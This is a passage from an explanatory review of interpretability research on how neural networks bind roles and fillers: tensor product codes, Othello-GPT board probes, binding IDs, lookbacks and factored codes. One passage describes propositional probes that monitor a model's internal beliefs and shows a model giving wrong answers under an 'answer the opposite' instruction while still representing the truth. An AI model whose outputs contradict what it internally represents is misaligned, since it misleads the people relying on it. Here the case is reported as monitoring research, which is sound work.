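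Edits in GPT-OSS have an average success rate of 90.3%, which has been cited as evidence that the model's symbols affect its behaviour without being exact. But even a model with exact symbols could score below 100%, because an edit can also fail when the fitted vectors are slightly off or the hand-chosen roles are not quite the right ones.

The decoder's better performance on fitted vectors than on real ones is better evidence, since the fit seems to isolate a structure that is harder to read in the original. Still, the rest of the hidden state may not be imprecision in the symbols. It could be other information that GPT-OSS uses, such as what might come next in the text, and adding unrelated content to an exact tensor product representation could lower a decoder's accuracy just as much. McCoy and colleagues themselves suspect that the deviations are more than noise and may help networks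 combine rules with statistical patterns, as natural language seems to require.

The edits are also relevant to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a constituent cannot cause anything if no unit represents it. No unit in GPT-OSS represents *clever* as an adjective of the object, and the edit slightly changes every number in a hidden state. Yet subtracting that constituent and adding another usually changes the answer as predicted. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the activities of individual units are still the only causes, but the constituents at least let us predict the effects of an intervention. The edits do not answer their other argument, that systematicity has to follow from a system's architecture, because these networks learned their tensor product codes.

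The networks' success in learning them suggests that symbolic structure can emerge in a system that starts without any, which matters for the debate on whether people are born with the capacity for symbols. However, McCoy and colleagues, citing *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), point out that this may depend on training data that symbolic systems produced. Language models also learn from far more words than a child hears, so a child might need an inborn capacity for symbols that the models do not.

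Other studies look for symbols in the computations networks perform rather than in how they store information. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* uses causal methods to compare small networks trained on number tasks with explicit symbolic algorithms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) describes three stages of *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Early heads convert tokens into abstract variables based on the relations between them. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and late heads retrieve the token for that variable. Such mechanisms might build or read tensor product codes, but the fits to GPT-OSS do not test whether they do.

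### Why compositional codes may not generalise

Networks often fail to handle familiar words in new roles, which they should be able to do if they compose roles and fillers systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that were trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

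They suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for the combinations it encounters. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that learns a separate vector for each word from text. Suppose its vectors obey *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen*. The method does not enforce this pattern, because each vector is an independent entry in a table. The pattern arises only because training adjusts all four entries. If *queen* never occurred in the training text, its vector would stay arbitrary. A researcher could still predict what it should be from the other three, but the system would not use that prediction.

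The held-out pair test puts the researcher in the same position. A fit can predict the vector for *scientist* as a subject from other combinations, but GPT-OSS had presumably seen *scientist* as a subject many times, so the test doesn't show what it would do with a word that appeared in its training only as an object. Unlike word2vec, a transformer computes its hidden states from the input instead of looking them up, which might make it more or less prone to the same failure. McCoy and colleagues offer the explanation only as a hypothesis. A direct test would leave the same pairs out of a network's own training, then check whether its hidden states for those pairs match the tensor product's predictions.

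## The board state inside Othello-GPT

McCoy and colleagues had to choose the roles in a sentence by hand, but on a game board the roles are obvious, because each square is a role filled by a black disc, a white disc or nothing. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer, *Othello-GPT*, trained on the game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

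Othello-GPT has eight layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without games that open with C5 (one of the four possible openings) still had an error rate of 0.02%.

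To find legal moves, the network has to represent the colour of the disc on each occupied square. A sum of separate square and colour vectors would not preserve which colour goes with which square, just as a sum of separate word and position vectors does not preserve which word is in which position.

### Reading the board with 192 directions

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer, while probes made from small non-linear networks were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

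Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% for black and white labels.

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If *mine* is 1 and *yours* is −1, and the turn is 1 for black and −1 for white, the product is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can recover either factor from the hidden state, but it can't compute their product.

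Part of the 99.6% accuracy requires little knowledge of the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that a linear decoder that uses where each player placed discs, but not the later flips, would get 80.3% of squares right with mine/yours labels and 76.2% with black/white labels. The remaining 20 points or so depend on tracking the flips. The black/white probes do no better than a decoder that doesn't use the flips.

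The probes have 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Lee, Canby and colleagues list them in their survey as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for a disc's opposite owner to the hidden states, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

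Othello-GPT's hidden state doesn't seem to contain a second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes removing a square's probe directions from the hidden state and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels.

Taken at face value, the 192 directions are atomic pair concepts, one for each pair of a square and a state. The probes don't connect "C4 is mine" with "C4 is yours" or with "C5 is mine". Othello-GPT has room for such a code, since 192 directions fit easily into 512 dimensions. Sharing parts between pairs is much less necessary here than in a language model with 50,000 words.

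### The tensor product probe

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe whose parts are shared. It first multiplies the hidden state h by a learned table of weights M to produce a small matrix B. It then gives each square s and colour c (with "empty" counted as a colour) the score

r_sᵀ B f_c

where r_s is a learned vector for the square and f_c a learned vector for the colour. The colour with the highest score is the probe's answer for that square. The vector r_s is the same for all three colours, and f_c is the same for all 64 squares.

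Suppose the colour vectors are (−1, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for mine and (1, −1) for yours. If r_sᵀB is (2, −1) for some square, the scores are −2 for empty, 1 for mine and 3 for yours, so the probe predicts "yours". The first coordinate encodes whether the square is occupied, and the second encodes who owns it. The colour vectors that Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg obtained have a similar layout, with a main axis that separates empty from occupied and a next axis that separates the two players.

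The *bilinear* probe treats each square as a single role. A *trilinear* version splits the square into a row and a column. It turns the hidden state into a three-dimensional block T and scores row i, column j and colour c as

Σ Tₐᵦₖ (uᵢ)ₐ (vⱼ)ᵦ (f_c)ₖ

where uᵢ is the vector for the row and vⱼ the vector for the column.

| Probe | Numbers extracted from the hidden state | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
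| Linear, one for each square | 192 | 98,304 |
| Bilinear | 52 × 2 | 56,582 |
| Trilinear | 8 × 8 × 2 | 65,670 |

All three are right on about 99% of squares. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a bilinear probe of the same size with their own settings and got 99.20%, compared with 99.37% for linear probes.

A probe predicts labels from the hidden state, whereas the tensor product encoder predicts the hidden state from its roles and fillers. Probing is easier because the probe only needs the information in the hidden state that helps predict the labels.

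### Editing squares

To change a square's colour, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg used the same kind of edit as constituent surgery. They computed the change in B,

ΔB = r_s (f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and converted it into a change in the hidden state with the pseudo-inverse of M, which is the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. They added the result at the latest move in every layer. On 1,000 test positions, the predicted moves matched the altered board with almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

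The ordinary linear probes did about as well, so the edits give no reason to prefer the tensor product probe. The near-zero errors are also something of a best case, because the researchers tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 separately for each position. The edits confirm that the directions affect Othello-GPT's moves, but they can't establish whether the network builds those directions from squares and colours.

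### Getting the linear probes back

Once a square and a colour are fixed, the tensor product score is a linear function of the hidden state, as unbinding always is. The tensor product probe therefore contains 192 linear probes, with weights

w_{s,c} = Mᵀ vec(r_s f_cᵀ)

where M is written with one row for each entry of B, and vec writes a table as one long list. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compared these vectors with linear probes that they had trained independently. They first subtracted the average of each set, because adding the same amount to all three scores of a square doesn't change the answer. With square vectors of 64 numbers, the cosine similarities were close to 1. With 56 numbers, they were still high.

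The algebra guarantees the match at 64. With 64 numbers, each square can have its own one-hot vector, and B then has one row for each square. Since M can put any two readings of the hidden state in that row, the probe can reproduce any set of 64 linear classifiers, however the network encodes the board. Two readings are enough for three colours because only the differences between the scores matter.

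One reading would not be enough, because if the colour "vectors" were the single numbers −1, 0 and 1, the colour in the middle could never have the highest score. The same would be true of any choice among three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found that their probe needs at least two numbers per colour, but they took this as a sign that the square vectors are not enough on their own.

The trilinear probe in the table is also a rewriting. It uses eight numbers for each row and eight for each column, which is enough to give every square its own pair of entries in T. Its learned row vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the first row's vector is no more similar to the second's than to the eighth's. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that Othello-GPT represents rows and columns separately.

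### What the compressed probe adds

Only a probe too small to reproduce the linear probes can provide evidence for shared structure. The bilinear probe in the table uses a vector of 52 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so these vectors can't be linearly independent.

With the colour vectors from the example above, M splits into two tables, M₁ for the first column of B and M₂ for the second. The direction for "occupied" at square s is M₁ᵀr_s, and the direction for ownership is M₂ᵀr_s. If a weighted sum of the square vectors is zero, the same weighted sum of the "occupied" directions must also be zero, as must that of the ownership directions. The 64 square vectors lie in 52 dimensions, so there are at least 12 independent relations of this kind. We would not expect unrelated atomic pairs to satisfy these relations exactly.

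Othello-GPT might not use the same square vector for occupancy and ownership, because it computes them differently. A square that someone has played on stays occupied, so the network can get occupancy almost directly from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention sublayer. Ownership depends on which pieces have been flipped, and accuracy on the full board keeps rising until the later layers.

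The parameter counts overstate the compression. Only differences between scores matter in a linear classifier, so it needs two directions per square instead of three, or 65,536 weights instead of 98,304. This reduction would apply to any network and accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gap in parameter count between the linear and bilinear probes, so shared structure can account for only the rest.

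Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also checked whether the linear probes simply have low rank, with their 192 directions lying close to a lower-dimensional space. They tested this with a *truncated singular value decomposition*, which keeps only the k most important dimensions of the weight matrix.

| Probe | Dimensions kept | Size relative to the tensor product probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated linear | 80 | About the same | 85% |
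| Truncated linear | 120 | 150% | 99% |
| Tensor product | At most 104 | 100% | 99% |

They conclude that the tensor product probe has found more than a low-rank approximation. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the linear probes, because truncation only keeps their weights as close as possible to the originals, while the tensor product probe's weights were trained to classify squares as well as possible. A low-rank linear probe trained directly on the boards would be a fairer baseline. The tensor product probe is also closer in number of dimensions to the truncated probe that reached 99% than to the one that reached 85%.

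A control experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt accuracy as evidence of a tensor product code. In the *random-coding* baseline, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg gave each of the 192 pairs of square and colour its own random vector of 512 numbers, and encoded a board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This code is atomic by construction, yet a tensor product probe trained on it was also 99% accurate. The probe can impose a product structure that the code lacks because 192 random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some M maps each vector to the table r_s f_cᵀ for its square and colour.

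### Squares that resemble their neighbours

The learned square vectors might distinguish the codes even if accuracy can't. Plotted in three dimensions, the vectors form a saddle-shaped surface on which the rows and columns of the board are visible. Li and colleagues had already seen a rough grid in the weights of their own probes, and a more jumbled one in probes of an untrained network.

To measure the pattern, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart the two squares are. They then predicted each pair's cosine similarity from its group's average. R² is the share of the variation in similarity that these predictions capture. They compared the 52-number probe with the random-coding baseline and with a probe trained on boards whose squares had independent random colours.

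| Probe trained on | R² |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 0.54 |
| Random coding of boards from real games | 0.24 |
| Boards with random colours | 0.03 |

Chance alone would produce the 0.03, because 63 group averages fitted to 2,016 unrelated values capture about 3% of their variation. So the probe's design does not create the pattern by itself. The 0.24 comes from the design together with the statistics of real boards, where the states of different squares are correlated. Othello-GPT's hidden states add something beyond both. A second measure supports this, since about 60% of the squares whose vectors lie nearest to a given square's vector are its neighbours on the board, including diagonal ones, while in the baselines many more of the nearest vectors belong to unrelated squares.

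The square vectors are not unique. Suppose two squares have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing these with (1, 0) and (1, 1), and changing M to compensate, leaves every score the same but raises the cosine between the squares from 0 to 0.71. Cao and colleagues saw this freedom in the colour vectors, where an angle changed from 131.3° to 104.5° between training runs without a change in accuracy, so they interpret differences between scores instead of the vectors themselves. The R² of 0.54 therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions training found. The baselines went through similar training, which makes the gap to 0.24 more informative than the 0.54 alone, but a single R² for each condition doesn't show how much R² varies between runs.

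The geometry is evidence against a code in which all square-state pairs have unrelated vectors, but it is weaker evidence for binding. A network could give "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" similar vectors, and do the same for "yours", without using the same vector for C4 in both cases.

### What Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg claim

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg claim that the linear directions in Othello-GPT can be factored into shared parts. They say explicitly that they are not claiming that the model computes tensor products, or that it has separate subspaces for squares and colours. They suggest that linear directions in other models may likewise be projections of a richer structure.

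That structure need not be multiplicative. They illustrate the idea with a transformer that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply numbers. Its hidden states form a cluster for each digit, and a linear probe can read the digit from the cluster's direction. The ten clusters sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, where the end depends on whether the digit is odd or even and the corner of the pentagon depends on its remainder after division by 5. Each corner of a prism is the sum of a position along its length and a position around the pentagon, so this example is additive.

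A held-out pair test would be more decisive for Othello-GPT. For example, a researcher could fit the probe only on boards where the opponent does not hold C4, then test it on boards where the opponent does. The random code should fail on the test boards. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg did not run such a test.

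## Binding entities to attributes in context

An Othello model has to represent the whole board in the hidden state at the latest move. A language model given the text *Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Peru* can spread the information over several hidden states, because each name and each country has its own. But it still has to record who lives where. It can't get this from its weights, which store facts such as the capital of Poland, because Alice and Bob appear only in the prompt.

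Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a tag to each hidden state, which they call a *binding ID*. With the pairs numbered 0 and 1, the four hidden states are

Alice + b₀ and France + b′₀

Bob + b₁ and Peru + b′₁

where each word stands for its vector. The tags b₀ and b′₀ need not be the same vector, but the model must be able to tell that they match. When asked where Bob lives, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. A tag does not depend on the words it marks, so if the text began with Carol and Italy instead, they would receive b₀ and b′₀.

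### Swapping hidden states

Most of the experiments used the 2023 model LLaMA-30b and prompts such as *Alice lives in the capital city of France*. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on two prompts about different people, then copied one word's hidden states in every layer from one run into the other. They left the hidden states of the other names and countries unchanged.

The researchers first tested *factorisability*, meaning that a word's hidden states contain the word, its tag and nothing else that affects the answer. Suppose one prompt begins by saying that Alice lives in France, and a second begins by saying that Carol lives in Italy. Italy's hidden states should carry the same tag as France's, so putting them in France's place should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Italy. The model did answer this way. When the researchers also replaced Alice's hidden states with Carol's,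 the model placed Carol in Italy. When asked about Alice, it gave all the candidate countries roughly equal probability, since her hidden states were no longer there.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested *position independence*, or whether the model pairs words by their tags rather than by their positions in the text. LLaMA encodes position inside its attention layers, so they could change a word's apparent position without changing its hidden state. They moved the two names past each other until the names had swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. Moving a country later in the text made it a slightly more likely answer for both people, which they treat as a general bias rather than part of the binding.

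These tests don't show that the model *adds* the tags. To check whether it does, the researchers subtracted the first name's hidden states from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The names should cancel out, leaving b₁ − b₀. Adding this difference to the first name's hidden states and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs, corrected for the bias towards later countries.

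| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags reverses the pairs, and swapping both sets restores them. If the code were multiplicative, each name would need a different edit, f ⊗ (r₁ − r₀). But averaging over many names would give f̄ ⊗ (r₁ − r₀), where f̄ is the average name vector, and this edit might be close enough to work for each name if the name vectors are similar. The result is good evidence for a shared tag, but the code could also have a part that varies with the name.

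Feng and Steinhardt also made new tags for LLaMA-13b by adding and scaling known ones. The model could use them as long as the tags of the two pairs were far enough apart, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close together. Tags from one task often worked in another. On prompts with three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on another task, compared with 88% for that task's own tags and 31% for random vectors. The edits were more effective in larger models in both families tested, Pythia and LLaMA.

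Feng and Steinhardt found one exception in a multiple-choice task, where the prompt listed options such as *C: Negative* and *A: Positive* before the question. According to the tag account, the hidden states at the end of *Negative* should contain the option and the tag for the first pair, but not the letter. However, copying those states from a prompt with the letters exchanged almost completely switched the answers of Tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model. The model had stored the letter and the option together, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*.

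### Moving the product into the comparison

Adding tags would not work if the model summed everything into one vector, because the sum would be the same if France and Peru exchanged tags. Added position vectors would fail for the same reason. But the model keeps a separate hidden state for each word, so exchanging the tags changes France + b′₀ to France + b′₁ in one hidden state and Peru + b′₁ to Peru + b′₀ in another.

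The model then needs an operation that detects matching tags. Let x be the vector for a name and y the vector for a country. A bilinear comparison with a matrix M gives the score

(x + bⱼ)ᵀM(y + b′ₖ) = xᵀMy + xᵀMb′ₖ + bⱼᵀMy + bⱼᵀMb′ₖ

If M gives no weight to the part of the space that holds the words, the first three terms are zero and the score is bⱼᵀMb′ₖ, which depends only on the tags.

Suppose each hidden state has four numbers, two for the word and two for the tag. Let Alice be (3, 1, 1, 0), Bob (1, 2, 0, 1), France (2, 2, 1, 0) and Peru (0, 3, 0, 1). If M is zero except for 1s in the last two diagonal entries, the score is the dot product of the tags.

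| | France | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 |

Attention computes scores of exactly this form. It multiplies the hidden state h of the current token by a *query* matrix Q, multiplies the hidden state h′ of an earlier token by a *key* matrix K, and takes the dot product:

(Qh)·(Kh′) = hᵀ(QᵀK)h′

So M is QᵀK. The model then copies information from the tokens with the highest scores. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare tags in this way, but they did not look for the heads.

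Adding separate scores for the two hidden states would not work. If the score were u(h) + v(h′), the two correct pairs would have the same total score as the two incorrect pairs, u(Alice) + u(Bob) + v(France) + v(Peru). The correct pairs therefore could not both outscore the incorrect ones, whatever functions u and v are. TransE had the same problem with tea and coffee. The argument also applies to a vision transformer, which keeps a hidden state for each patch of an image. A probe that adds separate scores for two patches cannot reliably detect whether they belong to the same object, but a bilinear probe can.

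The model therefore does the multiplication when it compares vectors, rather than when it stores them. As in RESCAL, the score is a weighted sum of all the entries of the outer product h ⊗ h′, but the model doesn't have to store that product. Tagging only requires adding one more vector, whereas a tensor product representation has to hold the products in every vector it stores.

That saving depends on each word having its own hidden state. This may be why McCoy and colleagues found evidence of multiplicative binding at full stops, where one hidden state represents several words.

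### Finding the matrix

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) estimated the comparison matrix, H, in Tulu-2-13b. They began with a prompt about two people and their countries, and moved all the tags to their midpoints so that the model could only guess between the two countries. Then they added a vector x to one name and subtracted it from the other, and did the same to the countries with a vector y. F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer after these changes.

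If the model compares tags bilinearly, changing only the names or only the countries should have no effect. In one dimension, F might be 0.5 + 0.2xy, which stays at 0.5 if either x or y is zero. The coefficient 0.2 is the mixed second derivative of F with respect to x and y. With vectors, these derivatives form the matrix H.

Swapping H's 50 most important dimensions, out of the hidden state's 5,120, between two names was enough to swap their countries. Swapping random subspaces did not work at any size tested. The swap using H also worked when the text included a third person, although the researchers had computed H from texts with two. But when Feng and colleagues used H to measure how well words matched, it did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

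They used H to build *propositional probes*, which translate hidden states into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, France). Linear probes first find the names, countries, jobs and foods in the text. The propositional probes then use the bilinear score to assign each attribute to the name it matches best. The researchers built the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on harder texts with six facts about two people. The table shows how often the probes got all six facts right, and how often the model did when asked.

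| Text | Probes | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 7% |

Replacing H with a random 50-dimensional subspace lowered the score on template sentences from 97% to 0%, so recognising the words is not enough. On harder texts, though, many errors come from failing to recognise the words. In the Spanish stories, the food probe found the right foods only 58% of the time.

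The last row shows that an instruction can change the model's answers without changing the pairs in its hidden states. The model still represents where Alice lives, even when it gives the wrong country.

### Looking back for the answer

Alice and France can share a tag. To answer the later question *Where does Alice live?*, the model must retrieve Alice's tag and then use it to find the country. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (2024) located a low-rank subspace that carries the tags. The tags appear to mark order, such as first or second in the text.

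Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses these order tags. In one of their stories, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes her container holds.

They describe the retrieval as a *lookback*. An earlier token holds an *address* next to some useful information, and a later token holds a *pointer* that matches the address. Attention turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and a high dot product between the two lets the later token copy the information. This is the bilinear comparison again. Answering the question takes two lookbacks:

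- In the *binding lookback*, the order tags for Carla and her container match those stored at *coffee*. The final token of the prompt then receives the order tag of the drink, "second".
- In the *answer lookback*, the tag "second" leads attention back to the second drink, and the final token receives the word *coffee*.

To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues used another story with different drinks and the characters in reverse order, so that the answer was *tea*, the first drink. They copied the hidden state at the final token from that story into the original one. When they copied it in layers 34 to 52, the model answered *beer*, the wrong answer to both questions but the first drink in the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered *tea*. So the copied state holds a pointer to the first drink in the earlier layers, and the drink itself in the later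 ones. They ran this test on 80 stories that the model had understood correctly.

### Lists of twenty pairs

The studies by Feng and Steinhardt and by Prakash and colleagues used texts with only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs, using ten tasks and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that order tags alone do not explain how models retrieve the answer.

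They call retrieval by order the *positional* mechanism. Despite its name, it is compatible with position independence, because a tag can record that a pair came second even if the pair's words later appear to move. They also propose a *lexical* mechanism, which searches for the group containing the word in the question, and a *reflexive* mechanism, which uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

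To separate the three mechanisms, they copied the final token's hidden state from one prompt into another. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. In the receiving prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. Each mechanism would produce a different answer after the copy.

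| Mechanism | What the copied hidden state specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word *pie* | pie |

In the small model gemma-2-2b-it, with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, which is consistent with the model encoding order only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped compensate for the positional mechanism's weakness in the middle.

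Word order determined which of the two mattered more. In *Tim loves tea*, the hidden state at *tea* can include information about Tim, but the state at *Tim* cannot include information about tea, which comes later. If the question is *Who loves tea?*, the model can't find Tim by looking for a name whose hidden state includes tea, so it relies on a pointer to Tim.

Copying a pointer and copying the answer would look the same in this experiment. The researchers therefore changed the answer in the second prompt to *cod*, a word missing from the first. The model did not answer *cod*, as would be expected if the copied state contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the state one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, the model answered *cod*.

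Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probability of each answer. The formula adds a bell curve centered on the position to a spike for each of the other two mechanisms. Its predictions scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group equal probability.

Order tags alone therefore fail to explain binding in long lists. They may have looked sufficient in 2023 because a list of two pairs has no middle positions.

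The lexical mechanism requires the hidden state at *ale* to contain Ann as well as ale, and a plain sum of their vectors wouldn't distinguish the word from its partner. Attention passes information through a matrix before adding it, so the state could have the form y + Bx, where y is the vector for *ale*, x the vector for *Ann*, and B a fixed matrix. This is a version of Wattenberg and Viégas's position-matrix scheme, which is a special case of the linearly transformed TPR. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test what form the stored code takes.

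### Tags for entities and relations

People usually have more than one attribute. In *Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin*, a tag that means "second person" fits both Austin and Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B use a two-part tag. One part gives the order of the entity and the other gives the order of the relation, so Berlin, which belongs to the second person and the second relation, is in cell (2, 2).

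They used linear regression to predict both numbers from the attribute's hidden state in a middle layer. Two to five dimensions were enough for an almost perfect fit, and when they plotted the attributes in two dimensions, the cells formed a rough grid.

In a perfect grid, the step from Phoenix to Perm is the same as the step from Austin to Berlin, so the tag for entity i and relation j is a sum:

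b(i, j) = i·u + j·v

where u and v are fixed directions. This code again depends on separate hidden states. If one vector held the sum of two tags, cells (1, 1) and (2, 2) would give the same total as cells (1, 2) and (2, 1).

The model also uses the grid to answer questions. Dai and colleagues tested it with questions such as *given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?*, which require inferring the relation from the example. When they shifted the relation number at *Perm* by one, the original answer became less likely and the answer in the neighbouring cell became more likely. Disturbing the grid directions lowered accuracy considerably, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

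Two of their results don't fit the idea that the tags mark only order. Attributes of relations with similar meanings, such as *works as* and *serves as*, also had similar positions in the grid subspace. And directions fitted to one topic, such as cities, did not always predict the numbers for another. The predictions improved when the researchers shifted one topic's hidden states to line up with the other's. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell from the difference between its averages in the two topics, so some improvement was almost inevitable and is weak evidence that the topics share one grid. The main experiments used synthetic texts, though in a dataset of real documents the researchers could identify the grid when the texts resembled those used for fitting. They did not examine how the grid interacts with other mechanisms.

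### Agents and patients

Order tags are less useful for telling who did what to whom, because the person who acts can be mentioned first or second. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) varied grammatical role and word order independently, using active and passive sentences, among others, about three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger). In one Qwen and two Gemma models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe at the end of the sentence identified an entity's role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy when trained and tested on the same pair.

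If the models added the same "agent" tag to every entity, a probe trained on two pairs should also work on the third. Such probes were only 59% to 64% accurate at the entity's own token (chance is 50%) and 28% accurate at the end of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the 28% result to the design of the test.

A multiplicative code could explain the poor transfer, just as a reader trained on fuzzy cacti could miss a fuzzy penguin. Dawlah and colleagues point out that reading roles from such a code requires a quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the hidden state, unless the entity vectors share a component, in which case a linear probe is enough. They report quadratic probes only for small subspaces, so the explanation remains untested. A linear probe trained on two pairs might also have learned details specific to those words.

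Averaging McCoy and colleagues' role edits in GPT-OSS over many words could help distinguish between the two accounts. The original edits depend on both the word and its new role. If the model adds the same role tag to every word, the averaged edit should work just as well, including on words left out of the average.

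## Additive codes for independent variables and for image attributes

Adding vectors loses the pairings between items only when the sum contains several items of the same kind. If a vector records one colour and one shape, the sum of *red* and *cube* is unambiguous, because *red* must be the colour and *cube* the shape. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether small transformers use an additive code in such a case, where a multiplicative code would also work (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026).

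### Joint and factored codes

The training data came from five hidden variables. Each variable changed state at random over time and emitted a symbol at every step. Three of them had three possible symbols and two had four, and each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations was a single token. The transformer received only token numbers, which did not indicate that each token had five parts.

To predict the next token, a model needs to know how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. For a variable with three states this takes two numbers, since the three probabilities add up to 1. (Two of the five variables have no literal three states, but two numbers also describe what the model needs to know about each of them.)

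A *joint* code stores a probability for every combination of states. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so the code varies in 243 − 1 = 242 dimensions. A *factored* code gives each variable its own subspace and adds the results, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

If the variables are independent, the factored code loses no information. Suppose two independent variables have two states each, with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The joint probabilities are the products 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, and a model that stores only 0.8 and 0.6 can compute all four.

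The joint code is a tensor product of the contents of different variables, whereas Smolensky's tensor product multiplies each filler by its role. In his terms, the factored code is a set of slots, one for each variable.

### Which code the transformers used

A linear fit recovered the probabilities for all five variables from the trained transformers' hidden states. This doesn't show which code the transformers used, because a linear map can also extract one variable's probabilities from a joint code by summing over the other variables.

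Shai and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most, to count how many directions account for 95% of the variance. The joint code would need 135 directions and the factored code 10. The transformers started at about 100 and settled at 11.

The hidden states in the main experiments had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code. But transformers with 480-dimensional hidden states gave similar results, so having too few dimensions doesn't explain the outcome.

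To find each variable's subspace, the researchers changed that variable's symbols while keeping the other four sequences fixed, and recorded the directions in which the hidden states moved. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and the combined space had 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. The factoring begins in the table that gives each token its initial vector. After training, this table had about 12 important dimensions, the number needed to specify the five symbols separately (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3).

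Recurrent networks factored less sharply. A simple one with a 32-dimensional hidden state matched the transformers, but one with a 64-dimensional hidden state used about 16 dimensions, still far fewer than the joint code requires.

### Dependent variables and noisy tokens

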